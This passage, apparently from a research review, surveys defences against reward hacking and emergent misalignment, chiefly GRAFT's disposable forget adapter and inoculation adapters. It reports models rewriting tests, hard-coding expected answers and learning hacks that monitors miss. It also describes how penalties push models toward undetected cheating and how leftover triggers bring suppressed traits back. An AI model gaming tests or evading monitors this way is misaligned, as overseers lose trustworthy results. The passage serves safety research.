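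Penalties do not always backfire. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared penalties, negative rewards and inoculation prompting on a coding task and a medical chat task. The best interventions performed about as well as training in an environment without the loophole. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and monitors for which penalties backfire, and did not measure how often this happens in practice.

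### Two adapters, one of them disposable

GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two adapters to every layer, a retain adapter R that the developer keeps and a forget adapter F that the developer later deletes. Where the layer's block of neurons used to output MLP(x) for an input x, it now outputs

MLP(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x)

Each g is a small block of neurons of the same kind as the original. Both adapters initially output zero, so training starts from the original model's behaviour. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the two adapters together increased the parameter count by about 0.7%.

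The model normally attempts its tasks with both adapters switched on. The monitor then determines which adapter learns from each attempt. With ℓ for the loss on one attempt and η for the step size, the updates are:

- On a flagged attempt, F ← F − 2η∇ℓ, and R stays as it is.
- On an unflagged attempt, R ← R − η∇ℓ and F ← F − η∇ℓ, each with the gradient for its own weights.
- On an anchor attempt, F is off from start to finish, and only R changes.

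A flagged attempt keeps its full reward, so with both adapters on, a detected hack receives the same reward as an undetected one, and the model has no incentive to switch from detected hacks to undetected ones. The monitor affects where the model stores a behaviour but not whether training reinforces it. Each reinforcement-learning experiment used a simple fixed rule as the monitor, which caught some forms of a hack and systematically missed others.

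The first update includes a factor of 2 to keep the monitor's verdict out of the reward. Flagged attempts train only one adapter, while unflagged attempts train two, so without this factor flagged attempts would change the combined model only about half as much. The verdict would then in effect act as a penalty.

The training algorithm, GRPO, raises a related problem. It samples a group of attempts at the same prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average reward. If a group has two flagged hacks and one honest success, each with a reward of 1, and one failure with a reward of 0, the average is 0.75. The honest success beats it by 0.25 and the failure falls short by 0.75. R learns only from these two attempts, so its training signal is mostly negative. GRAFT averages only the unflagged attempts, which gives 0.5, so the success counts as +0.5 and the failure as −0.5. According to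 Ward and colleagues, this change at least approximately preserves the policy that training aims for.

Anchor attempts are included because R otherwise trains only alongside F and might stop working once F is removed. The pretraining methods also train the network part of the time without the removable weights. But a good anchor task must have no loopholes, and a developer may not have such a task. In the toy experiments below, Ward and colleagues used the hackable task as the anchor and subtracted 2 from the reward of flagged anchor attempts. The monitor's verdict therefore did affect the reward in those experiments. However, only 128 of every 640 attempts were anchors, so it affected far fewer attempts than an ordinary penalty would.

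### Countdown-Code

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and a number puzzle called Countdown-Code. The model has to combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, such as 44, 19 and 35 to make 98. It gets one file for its answer and another containing the test that checks the answer, and it must return both. It can therefore either solve the puzzle or rewrite the test. Loophole-free programming problems from LeetCode served as anchors. Ward and colleagues trained GRAFT with eight random seeds and each baseline with three.

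With F deleted, the GRAFT model hacked on 1.6% of puzzles, compared with 4.7% for the base model. On a version of the task without the loophole, it solved 79.2%, compared with 60.2% for the base model. (These figures from the paper's results table give a gain of 19 points, but the main text gives about 16.) As a control, the researchers trained both adapters on every attempt and then deleted one. This model hacked about 22% of the time, so adding and deleting an adapter without routing is not enough to reduce hacking to the GRAFT model's level.

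A developer would see only the reward and the hacks that the monitor catches, not these hack rates. Ward and colleagues imagined a developer who ranks models by reward minus twice the rate of detected hacks. Among the models trained without GRAFT, that developer would have deployed one trained with a penalty, which actually hacked on 28% of attempts.

Inoculation prompting did worse than GRAFT on this task, where every puzzle had the loophole. When Ward and colleagues closed the loophole on half of the puzzles and told the model so in the prompt, inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on hacking, and all the methods solved about the same share of puzzles.

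The difference probably comes from which answers the model is trained on. In supervised fine-tuning, an inoculation prompt precedes a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and a prompt that tells it to rewrite the test makes it do so. If rewriting the test always earns full reward, the model can skip the arithmetic, and training cannot reinforce what the model never tries. Puzzles without a loophole force it to keep practising arithmetic. *Vili Kohonen's Shortform* argues more generally that inoculation is a remedy for traits that spread in unwanted ways and that developers should not use it against reward hacking.

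The comparison is also slightly unfair to inoculation prompting. Ward and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for GRAFT, penalties and preventative steering, but reused the rate from undefended training for inoculation prompting. They did write several inoculation prompts, some ordering the model to rewrite the test and others merely permitting it.

### What the forget adapter learned

Ward and colleagues then gave the models trained on Countdown-Code two other sets of programming problems in the same two-file format: HumanEval and a hackable version of LeetCode. The table shows hack rates and task performance in per cent. The hack rates add up the types of hack that were listed separately.

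| Method | HumanEval, hacks | HumanEval, task | LeetCode, hacks | LeetCode, task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.4 | 60.5 | 11.5 | 28.7 |
| No intervention | 29.2 | 44.6 | 62.9 | 19.5 |
| Reward penalty | 7.4 | 70.7 | 39.3 | 25.5 |
| Inoculation prompting | 6.0 | 61.1 | 24.8 | 26.3 |
| Preventative steering | 18.0 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 19.0 |
| Two adapters, no routing | 3.0 | 72.5 | 24.5 | 29.0 |
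| GRAFT, before deletion | 8.7 | 67.0 | 39.6 | 27.2 |
| GRAFT, after deletion | 1.2 | 68.9 | 9.9 | 31.3 |

GRAFT brought hacking back to the base model's level. Both persona interventions reduced it relative to undefended training, but not to that level. GRAFT's LeetCode figures somewhat overstate its effectiveness, because its training included loophole-free LeetCode problems as anchors. A model trained only on those anchors, without Countdown-Code, hacked on 8.8% of the LeetCode problems and passed 46.4% of the hidden tests.

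Before deletion, the GRAFT model hacked LeetCode mostly by hard-coding the answers that the visible test expected. This hack isn't possible in Countdown-Code, so training had taught the model something broader than how to rewrite a test file, and deleting F removed it. On the persona account, F had come to hold the character of a programmer who games tests, so GRAFT would be acting on a persona even though the method is described without reference to personas.

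But the evidence for such a character is thin. The base model already hard-coded 8.8% of its LeetCode answers, so training may just have strengthened an existing habit. The habit also depended heavily on the format. Ward and colleagues tried five prompts that looked less like the training task, and in four of them the hack rate before deletion stayed within about 2 points of the base model's. A programmer of bad character would presumably cheat in any format. These tests all concern cheating on code, so they don't show whether F also causes emergent misalignment, such as praising Nazis or recommending bank robbery.

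### Six toy environments

In Countdown-Code, the kinds of hack that the monitor misses never really appeared during training, so it is a poor test of whether R would have learned them. Ward and colleagues therefore built six small environments for SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, and tuned them so that a model trained under a penalty would keep hacking undetected. The tasks include adding two numbers, sorting a list and naming the country a city is in. On some prompts, the model earns extra reward for doing something useless, such as copying the list out unsorted or filling an answer with flattery. Each method was run with three seeds.

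Models trained with a penalty or with filtering still hacked, but almost exclusively in ways that the monitor missed. With both adapters on, GRAFT models used detectable and undetectable hacks alike and did not learn to distinguish them. After F was removed, they hacked less than the models from any other method and did better than the base model on the intended tasks. Suppression thus spread from labelled to unlabelled cases, as in the pretraining studies. However, the unlabelled cases here differed systematically from the labelled ones, while most of the pretraining experiments hid labels at random.

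Ward and colleagues also weakened the monitor so that it flagged only half, a quarter or a tenth of the hacks it could detect. GRAFT led to less hacking than a penalty did at every level, and often much less even when the monitor flagged only a tenth. But GRAFT also often did worse at the intended task.

Without anchors, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two environments and below the base model in a third, although leaving them out had made no significant difference in Countdown-Code. The researchers also tried using prompts without a loophole as anchors, instead of penalised attempts at hackable prompts. GRAFT then eliminated hacking even with 16 ordinary attempts for every anchor, while penalties left some hacking in five of the six environments even when half of the attempts were anchors. Training on these anchors alone often improved performance on the intended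 task, so some of GRAFT's gains in this version may not come from routing.

### Learning from recordings of cheating

The largest experiment used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-32B to imitate recordings of stronger models working through coding tasks at a command line. In half of the recordings, the stronger model cheated, getting a passing score while defeating the purpose of the task. Ward and colleagues labelled a random fifth of these hacks and left everything else unlabelled, so every hundred recordings contained 10 labelled hacks, 40 unlabelled hacks and 50 honest solutions. The labelled hacks updated only F, the rest updated both adapters, and a random 1% of the unlabelled recordings served as anchors.

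The researchers then gave each model 99 new tasks with exploitable graders. In one version of the test, they prompted the model to act as an authorised tester and get past the grader without doing the work. The GRAFT model never hacked. The untrained model hacked on about 30% of the tasks, as did a model trained with perfect filtering, which removed all examples of cheating. GRAFT solved about as many tasks honestly as perfect filtering did. Training two adapters without routing and then deleting one gave a hack rate of about 80%.

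Leftover triggers like this instruction often bring back an inoculated trait, so a rate of zero is striking, but it rests on little data. Zero out of 99 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7% (the top of a 90% Wilson interval), and Ward and colleagues trained each method only once, so another run could differ by more than that. They also point out that ignoring an explicit instruction may not be desirable. A company that wants to test its graders would need a model that follows such instructions.

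The results without the eliciting prompt are hard to interpret because most hacking rates were too low for the methods to differ much. Every method except undefended training and simply dropping the labelled hacks had a rate below about 5% of tasks. This includes the model with two adapters and no routing, which also solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did. Qwen3-32B may just rarely cheat unless asked. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, after fine-tuning on examples of cheating, the same model found about 35% of unfamiliar exploits when the prompt asked for them and under 5% when it did not.

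GRAFT's hacking rate under the eliciting prompt was zero. A method that only kept R from learning to hack should have a rate of about 30%, close to that of perfect filtering, so R must have learned something that works against hacking.

Suppose that one number, s = b + r + f, sets the probability of hacking, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The frozen model contributes b, and the two adapters contribute r and f. With the standard loss for a yes-or-no prediction, each hack in the training data pushes the adapters it updates up by 1 − p, and each honest solution pushes them down by p. Over a hundred recordings,

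change in r ∝ 40(1 − p) − 50p = 40 − 90p

change in f ∝ 40 − 90p + 2 · 10(1 − p) = 60 − 110p

At first p is low and both adapters move towards hacking. The combined model settles at p = 0.5, where the two changes cancel because r is still changing by −5 and f by +5. The labelled hacks keep pushing f up, which makes the model predict more hacking than the unlabelled recordings contain, so r falls to compensate. With enough training, r ends up below where it started, and deleting F leaves a model less likely to hack than the original. One anchor per hundred recordings is too few to stop this drift.

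This is conjecture, and a real model has far more than one number to adjust. But the result resembles the overcorrection that Grant and colleagues found with preventative steering, and the calculation doesn't refer to a character.

### Three candidate mechanisms

Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why R might learn little from undetected hacks. The first, which they call pre-empting exploration, applies when the combined model already earns full reward from detected hacks. An undetected hack then does not beat the group's average, so training does not reinforce it and the model rarely tries it again. This explanation fits Countdown-Code, where the undetectable kinds of hack never took hold, but not the toy environments in which such hacks kept appearing throughout training. It also does not apply to supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from fixed data and does not explore.

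Inoculation is another possibility. What F learned from flagged hacks may also make unflagged hacks likely, so R has little left to learn from them, as in the "explaining away" that Bhalla and colleagues describe. Ward and colleagues therefore group GRAFT with inoculation prompting and preventative steering, although in GRAFT, F learns the bad behaviour during training.

Their third candidate is absorption, with F taking most of each update from an undetected hack.

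One baseline in the Qwen3-32B experiment, an inoculation adapter, helps separate inoculation from absorption. The researchers trained F alone on the labelled hacks, froze it, and then trained R on everything else with F switched on. This comes close to the test that the pretraining studies lacked, in which the module stays active on unlabelled data but cannot learn from it. GRAFT did better than this baseline, so F's continued learning seems to matter. This does not prove absorption, because continued learning also strengthens inoculation. F gets better at predicting later hacks, which shrinks the error for both adapters. The comparison again rests on one training run per method.

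The choice of adapter gives less direct evidence of absorption. Ward and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA adapters localised hacking less well than their small blocks of neurons did. They explain this by a limiting case. If both adapters were unrestricted matrices added to the same weight matrix W, giving W + Δ₁ + Δ₂, their gradients would always be equal, and every unflagged attempt would change both by the same amount. The two weights in (a + b)x from the previous section behave the same way, and there the shrinking error was the only protection. Small blocks of neurons behave more like the products of weights, where a head start compounds. If localisation is worse when the adapters cannot build on a head start, absorption probably contributes to localisation. However, real LoRA adapters have low rank and only approximate the limiting case, and Roland and colleagues found that the type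 of module hardly mattered in pretraining.

Some evidence counts against absorption. In exploratory runs on toy tasks, gradient sizes did not differ strongly between the two adapters, whereas Shilov and colleagues had found a strong difference for Spanish and English text. This is only weak evidence against absorption if Ward and colleagues divided each gradient by the size of the weights, as Shilov and colleagues did, because that ratio can miss absorption. Ward and colleagues also describe the evidence for absorption as weak. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, which might at least distinguish pre-empted exploration from the other two.

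None of the three mechanisms is described in terms of a character, but two of them work only if F has learned something that detected and undetected hacks share. Under either mechanism, this could be a disposition to cheat or just a few features common to both kinds of text.

### Where GRAFT fails

If detected and undetected hacks have too little in common, deleting F removes only the detected kind. Ward and colleagues found such a case when they swapped the hacks the monitor caught with those it missed. Hacking still fell to about zero in two of the toy environments, but in the addition task the GRAFT model hacked about 60% of the time.

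GRAFT also fails when the model no longer attempts the intended task. In the sorting environment, the prompts without a loophole normally included a request for a particular output format, which allowed the model to tell them apart. When the researchers removed that request, the model copied the list out unsorted on every prompt, including those where this received no reward. Training therefore had no correctly sorted lists to reinforce. A penalty did slightly better because it makes hacking less rewarding and so changes what the model tries. GRAFT does not have this effect because it leaves the reward unchanged, though that is its main strength elsewhere.

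Unflagged attempts train both adapters, so part of what the model learns about the real task may also end up in F and be lost when F is removed. This may be one reason GRAFT often does worse than a penalty on the intended task. Ward and colleagues suggest weighing the risk of undetected cheating against the loss of skill. A developer with several monitors could also use some for penalties and others for routing.

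### Routing with a steering vector

GRAFT needs a monitor that can recognise at least some of the hacks. Ward and colleagues mention an unsuccessful concurrent attempt, also from 2026, to use steering vectors instead. It would have combined the two families of methods by using a direction built like a persona vector to route the gradients.

The experimenter built the vector from about twenty programming problems, each with a clean solution and a cheating one. Attempts that pointed along this vector would update only a disposable adapter. The test task came from *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark in which Qwen3-4B can pass a programming problem by redefining the function that runs the tests. Hacking was 0% after the adapter was deleted, compared with 32% without routing, but vectors unrelated to cheating also reduced it. One built from the difference between vampires and werewolves brought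 hacking down to 0%, and a random direction brought it to 9%.

To save time, the experimenter had mixed ready-made hacks from another source into the early batches, while the model wrote all the other attempts. Almost any meaningful direction could separate these hacks from the model's own writing, so the vector could work without detecting cheating. Even a vector about vampires worked, which exposed the flaw in the set-up. It should have failed, just as an inoculation prompt gives little protection when it doesn't describe the trait.

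When the model produced all of its own hacks, the vectors were poor at identifying them. The experimenter scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect and false alarms count more heavily than misses. The best vector built without labels from the model's real attempts scored 0.45, and the vampire vector scored 0.37. Even directions fitted to the true labels scored at most 0.69. A direction can steer a model towards a trait and still be bad at identifying which answers show it, because steering adds the same vector to every token and needs only an average effect, while routing requires classifying each attempt correctly.

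The experimenter then dropped the routing rule and used the vector only to set the starting weights of two LoRA adapters, one pointing towards cheating and the other away from it, hoping that hacks would collect in the first. Deleting the cheating adapter after training reduced the model's hacking rate from 53% of problems to 20%. Much of that drop may have little to do with the vector's meaning, because the rate still ended up at 22% with the signs reversed. The evaluations used only 32 held-out problems, too few to tell 20% from 22%. LoRA adapters were also an unfortunate choice, because they localised hacking poorly in Ward and colleagues' experiments.

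## Inoculation adapters: supplying the unwanted trait through weights instead of a prompt

In GRAFT, the disposable adapter learns the bad behaviour while the rest of the model trains. A developer can also teach an adapter the behaviour beforehand and then freeze it, as Ward and colleagues did for one of their baselines. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Inoculation Adapters* as an alternative to the inoculation prompt. Like the prompt, the adapter supplies the unwanted trait during training, but it does so through weights, without a description of the trait in the model's input. Comparing the two methods helps show which effects of inoculation depend on text.

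### Three steps

The developer first trains a LoRA adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. The developer then freezes this inoculation adapter, attaches it to the model, and trains a new task adapter on the real data, which show the wanted and unwanted traits together. Finally, the developer discards the inoculation adapter and deploys the model with the task adapter alone. For an original weight matrix W, the model uses

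W + B_I A_I + B_T A_T

during the second step and W + B_T A_T afterwards, where I stands for the inoculation adapter and T for the task adapter. Only the task adapter changes in the second step.

In one experiment, Riché and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. They wanted the model to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. They trained the inoculation adapter on 5,000 questions from a general chat dataset, with answers that another model had rewritten to be egregiously misaligned. In six settings, adapters trained on the same questions as the task data suppressed the unwanted trait no better, within the margin of error, than adapters trained on unrelated questions.

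The researchers explain the method the same way as inoculation prompting. In most settings, attaching the inoculation adapter lowered the loss at the start of training, which left the task adapter less to learn.

They also built two gated versions. In the first, a small trainable gate reads the model's internal state at each token and turns the inoculation adapter up or down:

g(x) = σ(Vx + b)

Here x is the internal state, V and b are trainable, and σ maps each output to a value between 0 and 1. The gate starts at 0.5 and learns 30 times as fast as the task adapter. In the complementary version, the task adapter is also multiplied by 1 − g(x), so it contributes less wherever the inoculation adapter contributes more.

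### Suppression and retention in nine settings

Riché and colleagues tested the adapters on models from five families, each with one trait to keep and one to suppress.

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stating how confident it is | Poetic style |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Citing academic sources | Misalignment from bad medical advice |
| OLMo-2-32B | Technical terms | Misalignment from risky financial advice |
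| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Capital letters |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Qwen3-32B | Advertising products | Misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Llama-3.1-70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Capital letters | Hate speech |
| Gemma-2-27B (base model) | Capital letters | Sycophancy |

They measured both traits on questions unlike the training data. This guards against methods that look good because they stop the model from learning or generalising at all. For example, a learning rate of zero would prevent emergent misalignment, but the model would learn nothing.

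The comparison included four baselines: inoculation prompting, preventative steering, a penalty that keeps the model close to its original answers on neutral questions, and a method that removes chosen directions from the activations during training. Averaged over the nine settings, the plain inoculation adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. The gated version kept about as much of the wanted trait as steering did and suppressed the unwanted trait more. The complementary version kept about as much of the wanted trait as undefended training did and suppressed the unwanted trait about as much as steering did. The penalty and the direction-removal method did worse on average.

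The adapters did better on average, but the confidence intervals are so wide that Riché and colleagues draw no firm conclusions beyond these nine settings. Results also varied a lot between settings. In the four misalignment settings, the intervals for individual results are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if ten answers to the same question were independent. However, the comparison in those four settings somewhat favoured the baselines, because the researchers used the best of three candidate prompts for each of inoculation prompting and steering, but used the first inoculation adapter they trained.

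### A trait that no prompt can elicit

Inoculation prompting needs a prompt that makes the model show the unwanted trait. Riché and colleagues chose three settings in which their prompts largely failed to do this, and the clearest is the cipher. The cipher shifts the first letter of each word 7 places forward in the alphabet, the second letter 8 places, the third 9, and so on. The French word "chat" (cat) becomes "jpjd". (In words of fifteen letters or more, the shift drops back to 0 at the fifteenth letter and starts rising again.)

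The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B on 50,000 answers translated into French and then enciphered. They wanted the model to learn to answer in French but not in the cipher. Without a defence, the model gradually learned the cipher. The quality of its decoded French rose from close to 0 after 5,000 examples to about 0.05 after 15,000 and above 0.20 after 50,000.

The inoculation prompt stated the cipher's full rule, but the model could not follow it, and training with the prompt did not stop the model from learning the cipher. With any of the three kinds of inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the fine-tuning data contained no ordinary French. This resembles the model that learned to write capitalised English from capitalised Spanish. The inoculation adapter supplied the cipher, so the task adapter mainly had to supply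 the French.

In the other two settings, Qwen2.5-7B refused to produce hate speech when prompted, and the Gemma base model, which had no instruction training, did not follow prompts reliably. The adapters were among the best methods in all three settings, and only they reduced Gemma's sycophancy, though they did not eliminate it. Preventative steering did well in two of the three.

An exact description of the cipher gave no protection, but weights that produced the cipher did. Inoculation therefore can't work only by telling the model which role it is playing. This weakens a version of the persona account in which inoculation depends on the prompt's description of the trait. It doesn't weaken the broader claim that training shifts the model's character, because that claim implies nothing about ciphers. In the misalignment settings, Riché and colleagues trained the inoculation adapter on the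 answers of an egregiously misaligned assistant. If the persona account is right, the adapter could have learned that assistant's character and supplied it through weights, but the researchers did not examine what the adapters represent.

### Does the wording matter?

If a prompt helps only by bringing out the trait, its wording should matter only through its effect on the model's behavior. Tan and colleagues tested four prompts on the insecure-code data. A general prompt called the model malicious and evil, and a specific one said the model's code often contains subtle errors. Both prevented most emergent misalignment, but a meaningless string of characters and a placebo prompt that didn't mention errors did not.

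They also tested whether a prompt could inoculate through an association learned in training. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on capitalised Spanish answers, with one of these sentences as the inoculation prompt. "You are Bob" worked about as well against Spanish as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, while "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals. The name Bob has nothing to do with Spanish, so the protection came from the association the model had learned in the first round of training. This explanation requires only that the phrase make Spanish more likely, whether or not one calls Bob a persona.

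Riché and colleagues ran a similar test with adapters. Replacing the inoculation adapter with random weights of the same overall size gave about the same result as no defence. An adapter trained on the wrong trait, such as capital letters when the unwanted trait was misalignment, helped in several settings but much less than the right adapter. The adapters come close to the strictest of the three standards for reproducing an effect, because both methods fail or weaken when an irrelevant ingredient replaces the relevant one.

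However, irrelevant prompts can sometimes reduce misalignment. In a small 2026 experiment on bad medical advice, training with the system prompt "FLAMINGO BURRITO" reduced misalignment on non-medical questions almost as much as training with an inoculation prompt did. When the nonsense prompt was added back at test time, the model was as misaligned as one trained without any defence. It also gave harmful answers to new medical questions, with or without the prompt. The model had still learned the misalignment, but the nonsense prompt had changed where it appeared.

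The inoculated model in that experiment showed no significant misalignment, even on medical questions. But its prompt was a request for harmful medical advice, which is exactly what the training answers contained, so the model may have had little left to learn. A prompt that covers everything in the data can prevent learning instead of making it selective. The experimenter also trained each version only once.

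Riché and colleagues build on earlier experiments in seven settings, which found that a fixed training prompt can make any trait depend on the prompt being present, including traits the prompt does not mention. In these experiments, rewording the inoculation prompt thousands of times, so that the model could not rely on one phrase, usually restored the wanted trait, but in most settings it also brought back some of the unwanted one. With the insecure-code data, it removed the protection against misalignment entirely. Part of the apparent benefit of inoculation prompting therefore comes from testing the model without its training prompt, but the experiments could not determine how much.

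A nonsense prompt worked in one experiment and a meaningless string failed in another, and these results are hard to reconcile. The experiments used different models and data, and results with irrelevant prompts are erratic. In one of the seven settings, with capitalised Spanish, irrelevant prompts even made the traits carry over better to new questions. A model can tie a trait to a fixed prompt, but it does not always do so.

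### Leftover triggers

If the model has tied a trait to a context, a similar context should bring the trait back. Dubiński and colleagues found this even without an inoculation prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and harmless chat data. With up to 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, and fewer than 2.1% of GPT-4.1's. But when the researchers asked for answers in a Python template, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 with only 20% insecure code in training.

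The trigger can also be a topic. GPT-4o was trained on another dataset, in which 20% of the recipes were fish recipes that contained poison and the rest were ordinary. It then gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Further training on harmless data weakens such triggers but may not remove them. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples, a model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python template, about ten times the rate without it.

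After training with an inoculation prompt, even a prompt that contradicts it can trigger the unwanted trait. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies when a question used that format. They then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Inoculation worked in nine of them, and most of these almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt. With the training prompt restored, they made the claim in nearly all replies, and they also made it in a substantial share of replies under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results differed widely between training runs, and with a second inoculation prompt, only very similar prompts triggered the claim.

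Shared words do not explain every trigger. Tan and colleagues reported that a model inoculated with a prompt about malice became misaligned when told "You write secure code". (Their introduction gives the prompt as "You write insecure code", so it is unclear which one they used.) The model's internal state predicts triggers better. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* compared the state that each test prompt produced with the average state during inoculated training. In two Qwen models, this similarity had rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.77 with how much misalignment the prompt brought back, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for text similarity. When the suppressed trait was writing in capitals, which involves no persona, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 for the internal state and slightly negative for text, though all this evidence is correlational.

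Inoculation adapters leave fewer triggers than inoculation prompting. Riché and colleagues tested for triggers in three settings, using prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, shared its keywords or placed the model in the subject area of the training data. Inoculation prompting left triggers of all these kinds. The plain adapter left no new ones in any setting. The gated version left some weak triggers in one setting, and the complementary version left clear ones in two, though they were much weaker than those from inoculation prompting.

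The models could also have triggers that the researchers did not think to test. In two of the settings, an AI auditor held 20 conversations with each of several models, and the researchers collected the user messages that drew the most harmful answers from any of them. These messages did not make models trained with the plain or gated adapter significantly more misaligned than the untrained model, which the researchers call weak evidence against such triggers. Direct requests for the unwanted trait could still bring it out after every method and, to a lesser extent, after training on clean data. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning weakens the model's tendency to refuse, whatever the method.

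### A trait tied to its training context

A simple model shows how much can be explained by assuming that the trait is tied to a context seen in training. Suppose training must raise the strength of a trait from 0 to 1, and the training prompt already supplies an amount q. The rest must come from a weight c, which acts in every context, and a weight p, which acts only when the prompt is present. Both start at 0 and receive the same gradient, so each ends at (1 − q)/2. After training, the trait has strength c without the prompt and q + c + p = 1 with it. If the prompt is worded differently every time, there is no fixed phrase to activate p, so c must supply all of 1 − q.

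| Training prompt | q | Trait without the prompt | Trait with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | – |
| Nonsense | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accurate | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Accurate, reworded each time | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

The model does not include a character, but it reproduces much of the evidence. A nonsense prompt hides part of the trait, an accurate prompt hides more, and the original prompt restores the trait in both cases. Rewording the prompt brings some of the unwanted trait back. The model also explains why a fixed prompt can weaken the wanted trait, for which q is 0. In that case, training leaves half of the wanted trait dependent on the prompt, and rewording the prompt restores the trait in full. An opposite instruction can work as a trigger if it resembles the original enough to activate p.

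The model also predicts that the triggers will be weak when the prompt accounts for nearly everything, because p then has little to learn. Dubiński and colleagues tested something close to this with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong answers it had written itself under the inoculation prompt, harmless and opposite prompts brought out no misalignment. The exact inoculation prompt brought out misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. In further tests of those two models, triggered misalignment was higher when the training data had higher loss, which one can compute without referring to a character.

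Better evidence comes from changing the contexts while keeping the examples the same. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, used datasets in which 5% of the examples showed only the wanted trait. They repeated these clean examples to fill a quarter of the training run and paired them with varied prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait. All the other examples kept the inoculation prompt. Across six settings with three runs each, the models showed the unwanted trait less often under unrelated prompts than after ordinary inoculation, and they kept more of the wanted trait. A control that repeated the same clean examples just as often, but put the inoculation prompt before all of them, also improved on ordinary inoculation, but by less.

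In the simple model, clean examples without the inoculation prompt push c towards 0 for the unwanted trait and towards 1 for the wanted one. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also replaced up to half of the responses under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. The unwanted trait then weakened under that prompt roughly in proportion to the share replaced, as expected if the model learns how often the trait occurs in each context.

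For adapters, the context explanation must also account for a loss of the wanted trait. Training with the plain inoculation adapter partly weakened that trait, although the task adapter should have learned it in full if the inoculation adapter only supplied the unwanted one. Training with an irrelevant adapter, made for the wrong trait, weakened both traits. Riché and colleagues suggest that the model may have tied both traits to the irrelevant adapter's presence, and the same could be true of the inoculation adapter. If so, the absence of triggers would not prove that the unwanted trait is gone, since it might depend on discarded weights that users cannot restore with a prompt. Reattaching the inoculation adapter would not be a clean test, because it produces the unwanted trait by itself. A better test would be to train with an irrelevant adapter, remove it, and then reattach it.

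The gated versions may leave triggers for a related reason. Their gate responds to the text, so it can turn the inoculation adapter down in some contexts. The task adapter then has to produce the unwanted trait in those contexts, which could later work as triggers. Riché and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The context explanation doesn't account for why so much comes back. The training data tied insecure code to Python, but the Python template also brought out misaligned answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The simple model treats the trait as one quantity from the start, so it can't explain why insecure code and those answers appear together. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts. On this view, a context that triggers the persona also brings out its other traits. The triggers themselves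 give the persona account little support, though, because someone who understood the instruction never to adopt an unexpected character should not respond to it by claiming to be Hitler.

### Subtracting the trait afterwards

A developer with an adapter for an unwanted trait could also fine-tune without any defence and subtract the adapter afterwards. This is weight arithmetic, which treats the difference between two sets of weights as a quantity that one can add, subtract or scale. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, use it to control writing style. They take the difference between models trained on contrasting styles and put it into a base model at an adjustable strength. To remove a trait, one would compute

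W + Δ − λΔ_I

where Δ is the change from undefended training, Δ_I = B_I A_I is the trait's adapter, and λ sets how much of it to subtract.

Supplying the trait during training and subtracting it afterwards are closely related. Consider a single layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, trained with squared error by gradient descent until the loss stops falling. Let P be the projection that keeps only the part of an input lying in directions that the training inputs cover. The deployed change to the weights is then

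Δ − Δ_I P with inoculation

Δ − Δ_I with subtraction at λ = 1

The two methods give the same result on inputs like those in training. They differ on inputs in directions that training did not cover, where inoculation leaves the original model unchanged but subtraction still pushes it away from the trait. Subtraction could therefore reduce the trait in contexts missing from the fine-tuning data, but it could also damage harmless behaviour there.

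The equivalence holds only for this simple layer. In a real network, fine-tuning changes the activations that later layers receive, so an adapter trained on the original model may no longer match the trait as the fine-tuned model represents it. Subtraction is easier to tune, because the developer can try several values of λ on the finished model, whereas inoculation requires choosing the method and its strength before training. But subtracting the trait once does not protect against later training. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found that behaviour could revert even though later fine-tuning reversed at most 2% of the edit to the weights.

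Riché and colleagues did not include subtraction among their baselines. Niels Warncke, a co-author, ran initial experiments on using inoculation adapters to make a model unlearn a trait, but the paper does not report the results.

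## Projecting fine-tuning updates away from safety-relevant directions

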